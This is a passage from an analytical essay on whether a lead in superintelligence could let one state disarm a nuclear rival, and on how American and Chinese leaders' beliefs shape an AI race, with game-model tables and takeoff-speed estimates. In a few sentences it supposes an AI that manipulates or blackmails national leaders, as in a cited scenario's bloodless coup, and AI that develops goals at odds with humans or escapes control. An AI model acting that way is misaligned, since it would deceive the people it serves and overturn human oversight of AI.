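- The leader can build the new weapons before its lead runs out.
- The weapons can defeat the rival's submarines, mobile launchers and command systems together.
- The rival does not adapt in time.

### Faster research and cheaper weapons

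Nuclear deterrence depends on a second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that stopping a second strike has been too expensive, not physically impossible. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so a defender who tried to keep up would run out of money. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would have the cost advantage.

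His evidence is that aerospace is largely desk work. At two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development accounts for 28% to 48% of spending and administration for another 21% to 22%. Defence products require extra paperwork and staff with security clearances, so they might become even cheaper. Components also take a lot of engineering labour to produce. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out its orientation, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

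These figures support a large fall in costs, but it may not be large enough. If AI made research, development and administration free at both companies, production would still cost 31% to 51% of the original total. For total costs to fall tenfold, production costs would also have to fall by roughly 70% to 80%. AI could do some of that work too, since production includes quality and test engineering. But the $100,000 interceptor would require a hundredfold reduction. Pimpale predicts in his shorter essay that costs could fall tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would only make the interceptor cost the same as the missile. In his longer essay, he allows for reductions of "orders of magnitude" but gives no worked estimate of how production costs would fall that far.

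Superintelligence might do better than the hard-working AI colleagues that Pimpale assumes. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the same question, describes a scenario in which the United States leaps years, decades or even centuries ahead of its rivals in military technology. But experiments would still take time. If a ten-year weapons programme includes two years of testing that can't be sped up, even infinitely fast thinking could only shorten it to two years. This premise is still the best supported of the four, because a superintelligence is by definition better than people at research. The doubt is about everything that comes after the design.

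### Building in time

Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to build what it needs for a disarming strike. He expects new satellites to take at least a year or two, and a full system for locating submarines to take two to four years. His missile shield would include about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. None of this requires advances in robotics, though better robots would help.

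Fearon thinks such programmes stall before their ideas reach the army. Someone has to build factories, settle thousands of small design choices and teach units to use the result, and the organisations involved have conflicting interests and incomplete information that no amount of intelligence removes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a similar doubt, citing Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and concluded that AI was unlikely to lead quickly to military dominance. On that view, military strength still depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Missile defence is also expensive at present. According to Winter-Levy, Washington has discussed spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

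Pimpale partly agrees. He considers manufacturing at scale the biggest uncertainty in submarine detection, because much of the necessary knowledge comes from workers' experience and AI cannot learn it from documents. His timetable also requires a longer lead than anyone has now. He estimates that the United States is about seven months ahead of China. Unless that lead became several times longer, China would have comparable AI before the United States had finished building. How much a lead grows depends on the speed of takeoff.

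Software could provide a military advantage with little new hardware. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, and a better AI could search them without any new factories. A cyberattack on a command network would need little new hardware either. If a decisive advantage arrived within months, it would probably come from software.

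### Finding everything at once

Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to defeat a second strike: destroy the whole arsenal first, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or intercept the missiles that survive. A realistic plan would combine them.

Submarines are the hardest target. The best argument that they can be found is that the United States found them during the Cold War. It placed underwater microphones in the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, which Soviet submarines had to cross. A commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the 1980s claimed to know exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were, in port or at sea. Radar satellites can now sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and laser satellites can detect a stationary one within 200 metres of the surface. Underwater drones could then follow it. AI would help most by combining thousands of faint signals,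 any one of which a human analyst might dismiss as noise.

But the ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Lasers do not work through cloud, and neither radar nor laser satellites can search beneath sea ice. Tom Stefanick, whose 2025 study both camps cite, examined the emerging technologies and concluded that missile submarines would remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. Pimpale does not dispute Stefanick's account of the balance between evenly matched powers, but argues that AI might put one side many years ahead of the other, a claim more about the size of the lead than about submarines.

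How hard missile submarines are to find also depends on who is attacking. Chinese missile submarines stay in shallow waters near home, where wakes are easier to detect. An American attacker would therefore have less sea to search, but would be exposed to attack by the Chinese navy while searching it. American submarines are dispersed across the deep ocean, and a Chinese attacker would need to search nearly all of it.

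Mobile launchers, which are large trucks carrying nuclear missiles, are a more promising target for AI. Machine learning is already good at tasks like finding a known type of vehicle in a large set of images. Russia and China also keep their launchers in garrisons at known locations in peacetime, so Pimpale considers a surprise attack with no preceding crisis the most feasible kind. Once the trucks disperse on alert, they can hide in tunnels or under netting, mix with decoys and move at night.

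An attack on command systems would aim to delay retaliation. Some nuclear states may launch on warning, meaning they fire their missiles when sensors report an attack, before the first warhead lands. Missiles from submarines close to the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while Pimpale estimates that leaders would need at least fifteen minutes to assess the warning and give the order. Hacking or jamming could add confusion. But a delay protects the attacker only if the other side can no longer retaliate after the attack. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry a sealed letter that may instruct the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed.

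Each of these tasks has a conceivable solution, but doing all of them within minutes and on the first attempt would be harder, because nobody can rehearse a strike against another country's actual submarines, launchers and networks. Fearon does not see how even a superintelligence could calculate a reliable probability of success for an operation with thousands of uncertain steps. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher on whom he draws, argues that combining the necessary sensor data may be a problem no computer could solve. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Fearon's weaker claim is enough to make a cautious leader hesitate, since the accuracy of a simulation depends on the attacker knowing secrets that the defender works hard to keep.

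### Would the rival stand still?

Fearon's main reply is that the defender has many cheap countermeasures, most of which do not require advanced AI. It can add decoys, randomise patrol routes and disconnect its command networks from outside systems. If the oceans became transparent, it could put missile submarines in a large lake such as Baikal or Qinghai, beyond the reach of hostile navies. If the attacker had a perfect missile shield, the defender could deliver bombs by underwater drone or smuggle them into the attacker's cities in advance, just as smugglers move huge quantities of drugs across borders despite great efforts to stop them. American missile defence appears to have already encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield can stop.

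Pimpale answers that the attacker would adapt too, and would do so faster because it has better AI. If the defender built more silos, the new cost ratio would put it at a disadvantage. If it tried to design a quieter submarine, that would take at least five to seven years even with excellent AI, and the search satellites would be in orbit by then. This argument is good against expensive countermeasures but much weaker against netting or decoys, and a cheaper interceptor would not stop a bomb already hidden in a port.

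Pimpale recognises that the attacker also has to choose between secrecy and openness. A secret programme gives the rival no reason to prepare. The attacker might, for example, disguise orbiting nuclear weapons as data centres, in breach of the Outer Space Treaty. But one successful spy could ruin the plan, and the rival won't surrender to a capability it doesn't know about, so the attacker must fight the nuclear war. If the attacker builds in the open, the rival might give in without a war, but it also has years to prepare. Large constellations of interceptors would be hard to hide, and a network of laser satellites would be hard to explain as anything but a search for submarines. Only the software route avoids this dilemma. Winter-Levy warns that a leap in processing existing intelligence could be invisible to the other side, leaving a dangerous period before it knew it had to adapt.

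The rival's technology would also improve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of capability levels. A state at level 30 might overpower one at level 15, but perhaps a state only one level behind could still defend itself. In that case, the leader would need a very large lead to overpower its rival, and the rival could shrink that lead by stealing models or sabotaging data centres.

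A superintelligence might think of something that nobody writing today has considered. Fearon answers that if one may assume any ability the laws of physics allow, no policy could guard against it. The one way around nuclear weapons he concedes is an AI that can reliably manipulate or blackmail a country's leaders. The bloodless coup in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is close to this, and it makes submarines irrelevant because nobody gives the order to fire. Winter-Levy accepts that new forms of power might bypass nuclear weapons, but he notes that sanctions, propaganda and cyberattacks have worked poorly at coercing nuclear states. Humans were using those tools, however, so their record is weak evidence about a superintelligence.

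Overall, the doubters have the stronger argument when the rival is a prepared nuclear power. Pimpale claims only that a disarming strike could become technically feasible, and his case depends on the attacker having a large lead and the defender adapting slowly. According to Patell and Guest, Coates concludes that technical conditions make a decisive advantage unlikely even for the only state with powerful AI. However, much of the relevant evidence is classified, including how well each navy can track the other's submarines today.

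### How many warheads would get through?

Stopping every warhead in a nuclear rival's arsenal would be difficult, as a rough calculation shows. According to Pimpale, the Pentagon estimated that China had 600 warheads in 2025, up from the low 200s in 2020, and thought it might have 1,000 by 2030. Not all 600 could reach the United States, so the figure is only illustrative. If an attack destroyed 95% of them, 30 would survive. If missile defence then intercepted 90% of those, 3 would get through.

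The expected number is

N × (1 − d) × (1 − i),

where N is the number of warheads, d the share destroyed and i the share of the remainder intercepted. To bring it below one with 90% interception, the attack must destroy more than 98.3% of the arsenal. If the attack stays at 95%, interception must exceed 96.7%. Either way, fewer than one warhead in 600 can escape both.

A defense that lets through one warhead on average is still far from safe. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one arrives.

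| Warheads | Destroyed | Intercepted | Expected to arrive | Chance that at least one arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 95% | None | 30 | Almost 100% |
| 600 | 95% | 90% | 3 | 95% |
| 600 | 98.3% | 90% | 1 | 63% |
| 600 | 99% | 99% | 0.06 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 90% | 5 | 99% |

But warheads do not fail independently, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200. Suppose an attack is certain to destroy everything except one such submarine, which it has a 15% chance of missing. On average, 30 warheads again survive and, with 90% interception, 3 get through. But the attacker now has an 85% chance of suffering no retaliation and a 15% chance of suffering about 20 nuclear explosions, a difference that a leader who looked only at the average would miss.

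Even intercepting 90% of warheads is well beyond current defences. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. Firing three at each warhead would raise the chance of a hit to 91%, but doing so against 30 warheads would take 90 interceptors. If each warhead came with nine decoys that the defence could not distinguish from it, it would take 900. These figures assume that each shot hits or misses independently, but a trick that fools one interceptor may fool them all.

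Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani, summarises their view as saying that even a 95% effective first strike would leave the geopolitical stakes unchanged. Most academic specialists would agree, since the 5% of weapons that survived could destroy many cities. American nuclear policy has long followed a different doctrine, damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities instead of twenty is a difference worth preparing for. Under that doctrine, AI could give the leader a valuable but not decisive advantage. Very accurate missiles with small warheads might also make an attack easier for a government to contemplate, since Pimpale estimates that they could reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands.

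### What remains if the advantage is not decisive?

Suppose superintelligence arrives as quickly as in the scenarios but leaves the rival's nuclear deterrent intact. The leader could still defeat countries without nuclear weapons. It might also seize or protect disputed territory that a nuclear rival did not consider vital, and Fearon gives the example of AI-assisted targeting in a war over Taiwan. Its economy might grow much faster too. But it could not impose a government on Beijing or Washington. The leader would have a very favourable balance of power rather than dominance, and rivals might eventually catch up. For Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the contest would hardly be a race, because there would be no point at which one side had won.

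The trailing power would also have less reason to attack, but only if it knew that the advantage was not decisive. In the earlier example, the leader has an 80% chance of winning, an attack has a 50% chance of working, and attacking does the attacker 0.3 of harm. The trailing power attacks only if losing the race would do it more than 0.75 of harm. Suppose that losing would do it 1 of harm if superintelligence were decisive and 0.3 if it were not. A government that was sure the advantage was not decisive would not attack. A government that was unsure would attack once it thought the advantage was more than 64% likely to be decisive, whether or not it really was. If attacking did only 0.2 of harm, that threshold would fall to 29%. Patell and Guest point out that an attack also requires other beliefs, such as that the United States is on course to obtain the advantage and that it would use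 it to threaten its rivals' survival.

Fear of losing the ability to launch a second strike could cause harm well before anyone decided to attack. Pimpale expects worried governments to enlarge their arsenals, shorten the time for decisions and rely more on launch on warning before the first of the great military projects he describes is finished. Horowitz (2026) finds that nuclear states seem more likely to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation when they are less confident in their second strike. A mistaken fear of being disarmed could therefore make accidental nuclear war more likely, even if no disarming weapon exists.

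The leader might also start a nuclear war and lose its own cities because it wrongly believed that it could disarm its rival. Even a leader that could do so might never dare to try. Lalwani imagines telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are, and asks whether he would believe it. To dominate without fighting, the leader would also have to convince its rival that it could be disarmed, but any proof strong enough to make the rival surrender might also show it which weaknesses to repair.

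## Do American and Chinese leaders believe AGI is decisive?

Governments decide whether to race or attack based on what they believe. In the attack condition, r and L are the trailing power's estimates of the danger, and W in the race model can stand for each government's view of the prize. A false belief changes these quantities as much as a true one, and no test can yet correct it because nobody has built a superintelligence.

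A leader can expect AI to transform the economy without believing that AGI is decisive, meaning that the first country to build it will stay on top. Di (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, judges AI to be at least as disruptive as the Industrial Revolution, and President Trump has said it could be bigger. Neither comparison implies a lasting lead, because Britain industrialised first and other countries caught up.

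### What American leaders say

The most direct official call for a race came in 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to and acquire AGI. The recommendation was not binding, so it is evidence of the commissioners' views rather than of a presidential decision. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes it alongside Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as signs that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States.

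Some Biden officials seem to have held the strong form of this belief. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three ideas became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT's release in late 2022: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that Biden's senior officials brought every background conversation back to China and calculated every move to keep China from getting there first. The officials spoke anonymously, so they had less reason to posture than in a speech, though they knew the reporters might publish what they said.

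Trump's own statements are blunter but harder to interpret. On 13 September 2026 he told reporters that he wanted to keep America's lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins" (Anews, *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China*, 2026). Later that month he said the race would have only a winner and a loser, and doubted that anyone could come second, according to a Russian news report (MK.ru, *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа*, 2026). Taken literally, this puts W at 1.

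It is unclear what Trump thinks the winner of the AI race would gain. In September he adopted "superintelligence" as a new name for AI in general. So when he told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins, he was talking about AI, in which he thinks the United States already leads China "by a lot", as Republic World's *Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence* reports. He compares it to the Industrial Revolution and the internet. He does not mention disarming a rival or ruling over it in any of these remarks.

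His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has apparently gone further. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. Amodei added that China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects, much as Fearon does, that a better model does not by itself produce military power. But a Treasury secretary who believes a Chinese lead would be this dangerous can influence policy whether or not the belief is true.

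Trump also seems to think C, the cost of uncontrolled AI, is low. According to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he argued that winning would help deal with the risks. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management. In the race model, restraint is least likely when W is high and C is low.

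### What American policy shows

If American leaders were sure that superintelligence would be decisive and was close, they would probably give up a lot of money to keep China from getting it. In December 2025, Trump instead announced that his administration would license sales of the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip, to China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* traces the disagreement to beliefs about timing. If superintelligence is close, each chip might help China reach it first, but if it isn't, a ban mainly shuts American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market.

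The sales fit a commercial idea of winning. Mark Beall told Congress that the United States was in two races with China, one for commercial dominance and the other for superintelligence, and he thought that officials understood only the first (Beall 2025). The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan calls winning the race "imperative", but it also recommends faster adoption of AI at home and more exports of American AI to allies. A government could do all of that without believing that AGI would give it a decisive advantage.

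How tightly each country guards its AI work is another test of whether its leaders believe AGI is decisive. Rendall and colleagues point out that neither country yet has the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further, claiming that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. If that is even partly right, Washington has failed to keep a rival out of the laboratories developing what its own commission wanted to treat as a new atomic bomb.

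Public spending on AI is also modest. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs estimate that five American companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mainly on AI infrastructure. Secret government budgets may contain more AI spending. Investors' expectation of profit is enough to explain the private spending.

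None of this proves that American leaders don't believe their own words. Governments act inconsistently, and a president may believe that AI decides everything but also want Nvidia's sales. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington who wanted a larger lead over China how large it would have to be before the United States could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, though people who had worked out when a lead becomes decisive would presumably have had a number in mind. Qian concludes that the fear of losing rests more on perceptions of threat than on measurements, and that officials often mistake Chinese plans for Chinese achievements.

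### What Chinese leaders say

Chinese official documents also describe a competition, but mostly one over using AI. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Its AI Plus plan of August 2025 sets targets of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but no comparable target for reaching AGI.

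Yu Xiaohui heads a government research institute on information technology. In *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, an article for the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, Yu (2026) reports that Xi Jinping considers AI a strategic question of whether China can seize the opportunities of a new technological revolution. Yu also cites a call by the party's Central Committee to seize the "commanding heights" of AI. The phrase refers to industrial applications, though it sounds like the language of a race. *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a survey by *Qiushi* and a research institute, places China in the first tier of AI powers and at a "critical window".

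Yu's article bears directly on r. Yu writes that leading models now improve in weeks instead of months, and that Chinese companies can often match or overtake key technologies within one or two such cycles. Chinese leaders who accepted this would expect any American lead to be short and would have little reason to fear permanent domination. But Yu was writing to encourage Chinese industry, and the party's leaders may get less optimistic advice in private.

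Xi stresses sharing when he speaks to international audiences. In July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation" and not a solo performance by one country, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He also promoted open-source AI, which anyone can download. A leader who doubts that one country can win outright would probably talk this way, but so might the leader of a trailing power who wants other countries to adopt its models and hopes its rival will slow down.

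Military writing offers no clear sign of a belief in decisive superintelligence either. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the Chinese military has sought AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Faster decisions could win a battle over Taiwan, but that is far from being able to disarm the United States. Internal military studies, which outsiders rarely see, could be quite different.

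Until recently, Chinese authorities said little in public about superintelligence. They have begun to say more, mainly about its dangers. In January 2026 *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, published a conversation with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Excerpts appeared in English as China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), under the motto "Better slow than sorry". In November an article in *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the article may express only the journal's view, and it does not call for slowing down.

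Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, took the opposite view in December. According to sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, he told a forum in Hong Kong that development mattered most and that fears should not lead to limits on it. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design or change their own goals. That exception is narrower than a pause, but it covers the systems that people worried about loss of control fear most.

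### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, calls the story of a US-China race for global dominance largely a fiction. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the race to AGI is mainly between American companies. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they draw on his work, so the two accounts are not independent. They also warn that China might feel compelled to race if American leaders keep announcing that there is a race.

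Part of the dispute is over who benefits from talk of an AI race with China. As Transformer recounts, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate of Chinese competitors in 2018 while arguing against restrictions on American innovation. Defence contractors that warned about China's AI won large Pentagon contracts. A motive to exaggerate does not make a claim false, and Transformer acknowledges that some advocates are true believers. But because companies share this motive, their many statements about the race are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent statements would be.

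China's actions fit two explanations. Beijing may prefer to spread AI through its economy because it sees the main benefits there, or it may want superintelligence but lack the chips to build it. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* cites both industry constraints and Beijing's policy as reasons Chinese developers compete on other measures. If the chip shortage is the main reason, China's restraint could end as soon as supply improves.

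Chinese ambitions also seem to be growing. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence", and the company's shares soared, as NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* reports. The AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites reports that the Bank of China plans to invest 1 trillion yuan and that officials have advised Chinese AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons.

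These facts show that some Chinese companies want to build very capable AI, but they are weaker evidence of what China's leaders believe. Company heads have shareholders to impress, and Alibaba's roadmap to superintelligence doesn't commit it to anything a rival could check. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. They also spend much less than American companies. Heffernan quotes estimates that China's main technology companies will spend about $102 billion in 2026, roughly an eighth of the American figure. According to some analyses, Chinese spending is growing by more than 80% a year, but American spending is growing nearly as fast.

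On the evidence published by December 2026, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rendall and colleagues are probably right that the Chinese state is not racing to superintelligence. A secret programme could exist, but a large one would need chips that China is short of. That doesn't mean China would stop if the United States did. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin, interviewed in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, dismisses the idea that China would press on while the United States slowed down. Gao's speech is a reason to doubt Graylin's view, because a country that isn't racing to superintelligence can still refuse to limit its AI industry.

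### Four combinations of belief

The race model from Roussel and colleagues uses the same W for both states, but its formulas allow different values. Suppose a government that believes superintelligence is decisive sets W and L to 1, and one that doubts it sets both to 0.5. Everything else stays as in the earlier example, with C = 2, a modest capability gap, f = 0.5 and K = 0.3. Each government knows what the other believes. The four combinations of beliefs then produce the model's four worlds.

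| Who believes | Race or pause | f × r × L for the trailing power | Ending favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Both race (Preemption) | 0.37, so it attacks | War |
| Only the leader | Both race or both pause (Trust) | 0.18, no attack | Deal, or dominance by the leader |
| Only the trailing power | Leader pauses, trailing power races (Subversion) | 0.19, no attack | Dominance by the trailing power |
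| Neither | Both pause (Safe Harmony) | 0.18, no attack | Deal, or ordinary competition |

If American and Chinese leaders both believe AGI is decisive, the result is Preemption, as in the earlier example, and the leader's 73% chance of winning is high enough to make an attack worthwhile. If there is no attack, or it fails, the race continues and probably ends in dominance or loss of control. Rendall and colleagues expect governments to be most willing to risk nuclear war if they can see a rival's AI undergoing an intelligence explosion, because that would quickly convince doubters that AGI is decisive.

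If only the leader believes AGI is decisive, the trailing power sees too little at stake to attack and would keep to a pause if the leader did. The leader could get a deal by conceding little, because it would be asking its rival to give up something the rival doesn't value much. If the leader races instead, it may reach superintelligence without facing an attack. It would then become dominant if its belief is correct and it keeps control of the superintelligence.

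The result changes if the leading country misreads its rival. Suppose that American leaders believe superintelligence is decisive and wrongly assume that Beijing agrees. They expect China to race regardless, so they race too. China's threshold for pausing against a racing rival is 6.21 even with W at 0.5, far above C = 2, so China also races. Neither government learns that the other would have kept a pause. The dispute over whether China is racing therefore directly affects the ending, because an exaggerated account of Chinese ambitions can be enough to make both countries race.

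If only the trailing power believes AGI is decisive, in the model the leader pauses and the trailing power races, with a 62% chance of overtaking it. Those odds are good enough that the trailing power has no need to attack. But a government that considers AI an ordinary technology has little reason to order a pause, and its companies would probably keep developing it for profit. In that case r returns to 0.73, and the trailing power attacks a leader that has seen no need to protect its laboratories or offer concessions. Bauschard cites a 2025 report from FP Analytics that describes a similar danger, which requires only that Beijing believe American companies are close to AGI. Beijing might then act against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort.

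If neither country's leaders believe AGI is decisive, war over AI makes no sense to either side, and mutual pausing is stable as long as both fear losing control. They may not fear it, because leaders who doubt that superintelligence would be powerful will probably also doubt that it would be dangerous. If C falls to 0.5, the trailing power races whatever the leading power does, so both race as ordinary commercial competitors. This need not end badly if they are right about the technology, but if they are wrong, a company may build superintelligence while both governments are thinking about market share, and the danger is then loss of control.

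Judging by the public record, the two countries are somewhere between "only the leader believes" and "neither believes". American leaders talk as if the winner takes all but do not govern that way, and Chinese leaders neither talk nor govern that way. That is fairly favourable for a deal, and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on superintelligence. *Qiushi*'s warning also helps a little, because it describes a danger to everyone and so raises C more than W. But these beliefs could change within months if an AI system's power became obvious.

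### Telling belief from talk

Public statements are poor evidence of what leaders believe, because people can have reasons to make them even if they do not believe them. A company can warn of a Chinese victory to avoid regulation. Trump can announce an American lead to discourage a rival or please voters, and Xi can speak of cooperation to reassure the countries he wants as customers.

Such statements should count for little, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a president does or doesn't believe in a decisive advantage. A believer would say "whoever wins AI wins" with 90% probability, and a doubter who wanted to sound strong would say it with 70%. Hearing the slogan should raise the observer's estimate that the president is a believer from 50% to only 56%. Suppose also that a believer would license advanced chip sales to the rival with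 20% probability and a doubter with 60%. If the president then licenses them, the estimate should drop to 30%. The licensing shifts the estimate more than the slogan does because a believer would expect the sales to help the rival win.

The best evidence would therefore be a sacrifice that makes sense only if superintelligence is decisive. The United States, for example, could refuse profitable chip sales for years, or impose military-grade security on its laboratories even though it slows them down. China could take chips away from AI Plus projects to supply a single frontier laboratory. It could also stop its companies from publishing their best models, since a state that expected a model to decide the balance of power would be unlikely to let its rivals download it. Continued publication is less informative, because a trailing power may give models away to win users.

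*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests tracking Chinese AI through data centres' electricity use, chip smuggling and lists of important researchers, and warns that Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress before. These indicators are better evidence of what China could build than of what it wants, because a data centre that serves millions of customers may use as much power as one that trains a single giant model. The licensed H200 sales could help to show what China wants. If Chinese companies use the extra chips mostly to run applications, Beijing probably prefers to spread AI through the economy. If they use the chips for a few very large training runs, a chip shortage was probably holding China back.

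## How much is a lead worth at different takeoff speeds?

Analysts usually measure America's AI lead over China in months. A four-month lead means the trailing power's best system today is about as good as the leader's was four months ago. The capability gap is the progress the leader has made in those four months, so the same lead can be trivial or enormous depending on how fast AI is improving.

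### From months to capability

If capability doubles every T months, a lead of M months makes the leader's system 2^(M/T) times as capable as the rival's. For a four-month lead, the ratio is 1.26 if capability doubles once a year, 2 if it doubles every four months, and 16 if it doubles every month.

The length of the coding tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, has doubled fairly steadily. The research organisation METR, which *AI 2027* cites, found that it doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. At the faster rate, the seven-month lead that Pimpale estimates would let American systems handle tasks about 3.4 times as long as those Chinese systems can handle. That would be a real advantage in software engineering, but nobody knows how to convert it into military power.

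The research multiplier in *AI 2027* gives another way to measure a lead. At a multiplier of 50, a four-month lead is worth 200 months of ordinary progress, or nearly 17 years. A trailing power whose own multiplier stayed at 10 would need 20 months to make the same progress.

### Why the gap would be smaller than that

The multiplier applies only to algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress in *AI 2027*. The rest comes from growth in computing power, which continues at its normal pace, so a multiplier of 10 makes AI as a whole improve only about five times faster. By the same reasoning, a multiplier of 50 speeds up total progress about 25 times, and the 200 months shrink to about 100.

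Computing power also limits the research itself, because new ideas have to be tested in experiments. By March 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, but this only quadruples the speed of its algorithmic progress. By September its AI researchers do a year's thinking every week, but they spend much of that time waiting for computers.

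Research also has diminishing returns. If ordinary science would reach its limits after five to ten years, a laboratory working 50 times faster would reach them in about five to ten weeks. Even a large gap would then close within months, unless the leader found a new approach with room to improve.

A lead in software may not bring an equal lead in industry. *AI 2027* guesses that a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself in less than a year, since a car factory already produces its own weight in cars in that time. If software doubled in capability every month and the robot economy doubled every year, a four-month lead would give the leader software 16 times as capable but only 26% more robots. *AI 2027* also says that robots might eventually double in weeks, in which case industry would no longer hold the leader back. Weapons still need testing, and a rival might catch up in software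 before the leader had built much with it.

Knowledge also spreads to rivals. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), illustrates this with a technology gap that halves in about five years if nothing else affects it. At that rate, diffusion would close about 13% of the gap during a one-year takeoff and half of it during a five-year takeoff.

### How much of the takeoff fits inside the lead?

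Another way to gauge a lead is to compare it with the length of the takeoff. If the leader finishes the takeoff before its rival starts, the capability gap between them grows to the full distance from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts much longer than the lead, the rival is never far behind.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, it takes nine months to get from the first superhuman programmer to superintelligence. The authors of *AI 2027* think that progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in their story. Applying that range to the nine months gives the following results:

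| | Five times faster | As in *AI 2027* | Five times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff | 1.8 months | 9 months | 45 months |
| Share covered by a two-month lead | All | 22% | 4% |
| Share covered by a seven-month lead | All | 78% | 16% |
| Time between the White House grasping what is happening and superintelligence | About 3.5 weeks | 4 months | 20 months |

The shares assume steady progress. In the story, progress accelerates, so a lead is worth more near the end than the table suggests.

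The calendar year matters less than this range. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's overall timeline was close to the lead author's median forecast when the team began writing. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later variant of the story by the same group, the AI Futures Project, argues that much the same events could happen in 2030 or 2035, because they depend more on how fast takeoff is than on when it happens.

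The seven-month estimate of the American lead is uncertain too. Public tests can compare only the models that companies let outsiders use, so a laboratory that keeps its best system for its own research may be further ahead than it looks. Comparisons between freely downloadable models and the best commercial ones don't measure the gap between countries, because a country's strongest model may not be downloadable. Comparing current models also leaves out the resources each country has to build the next ones. China spends much less on AI, so the United States could pull ahead even if the two countries' current models were equal.

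### When a lead feeds on itself

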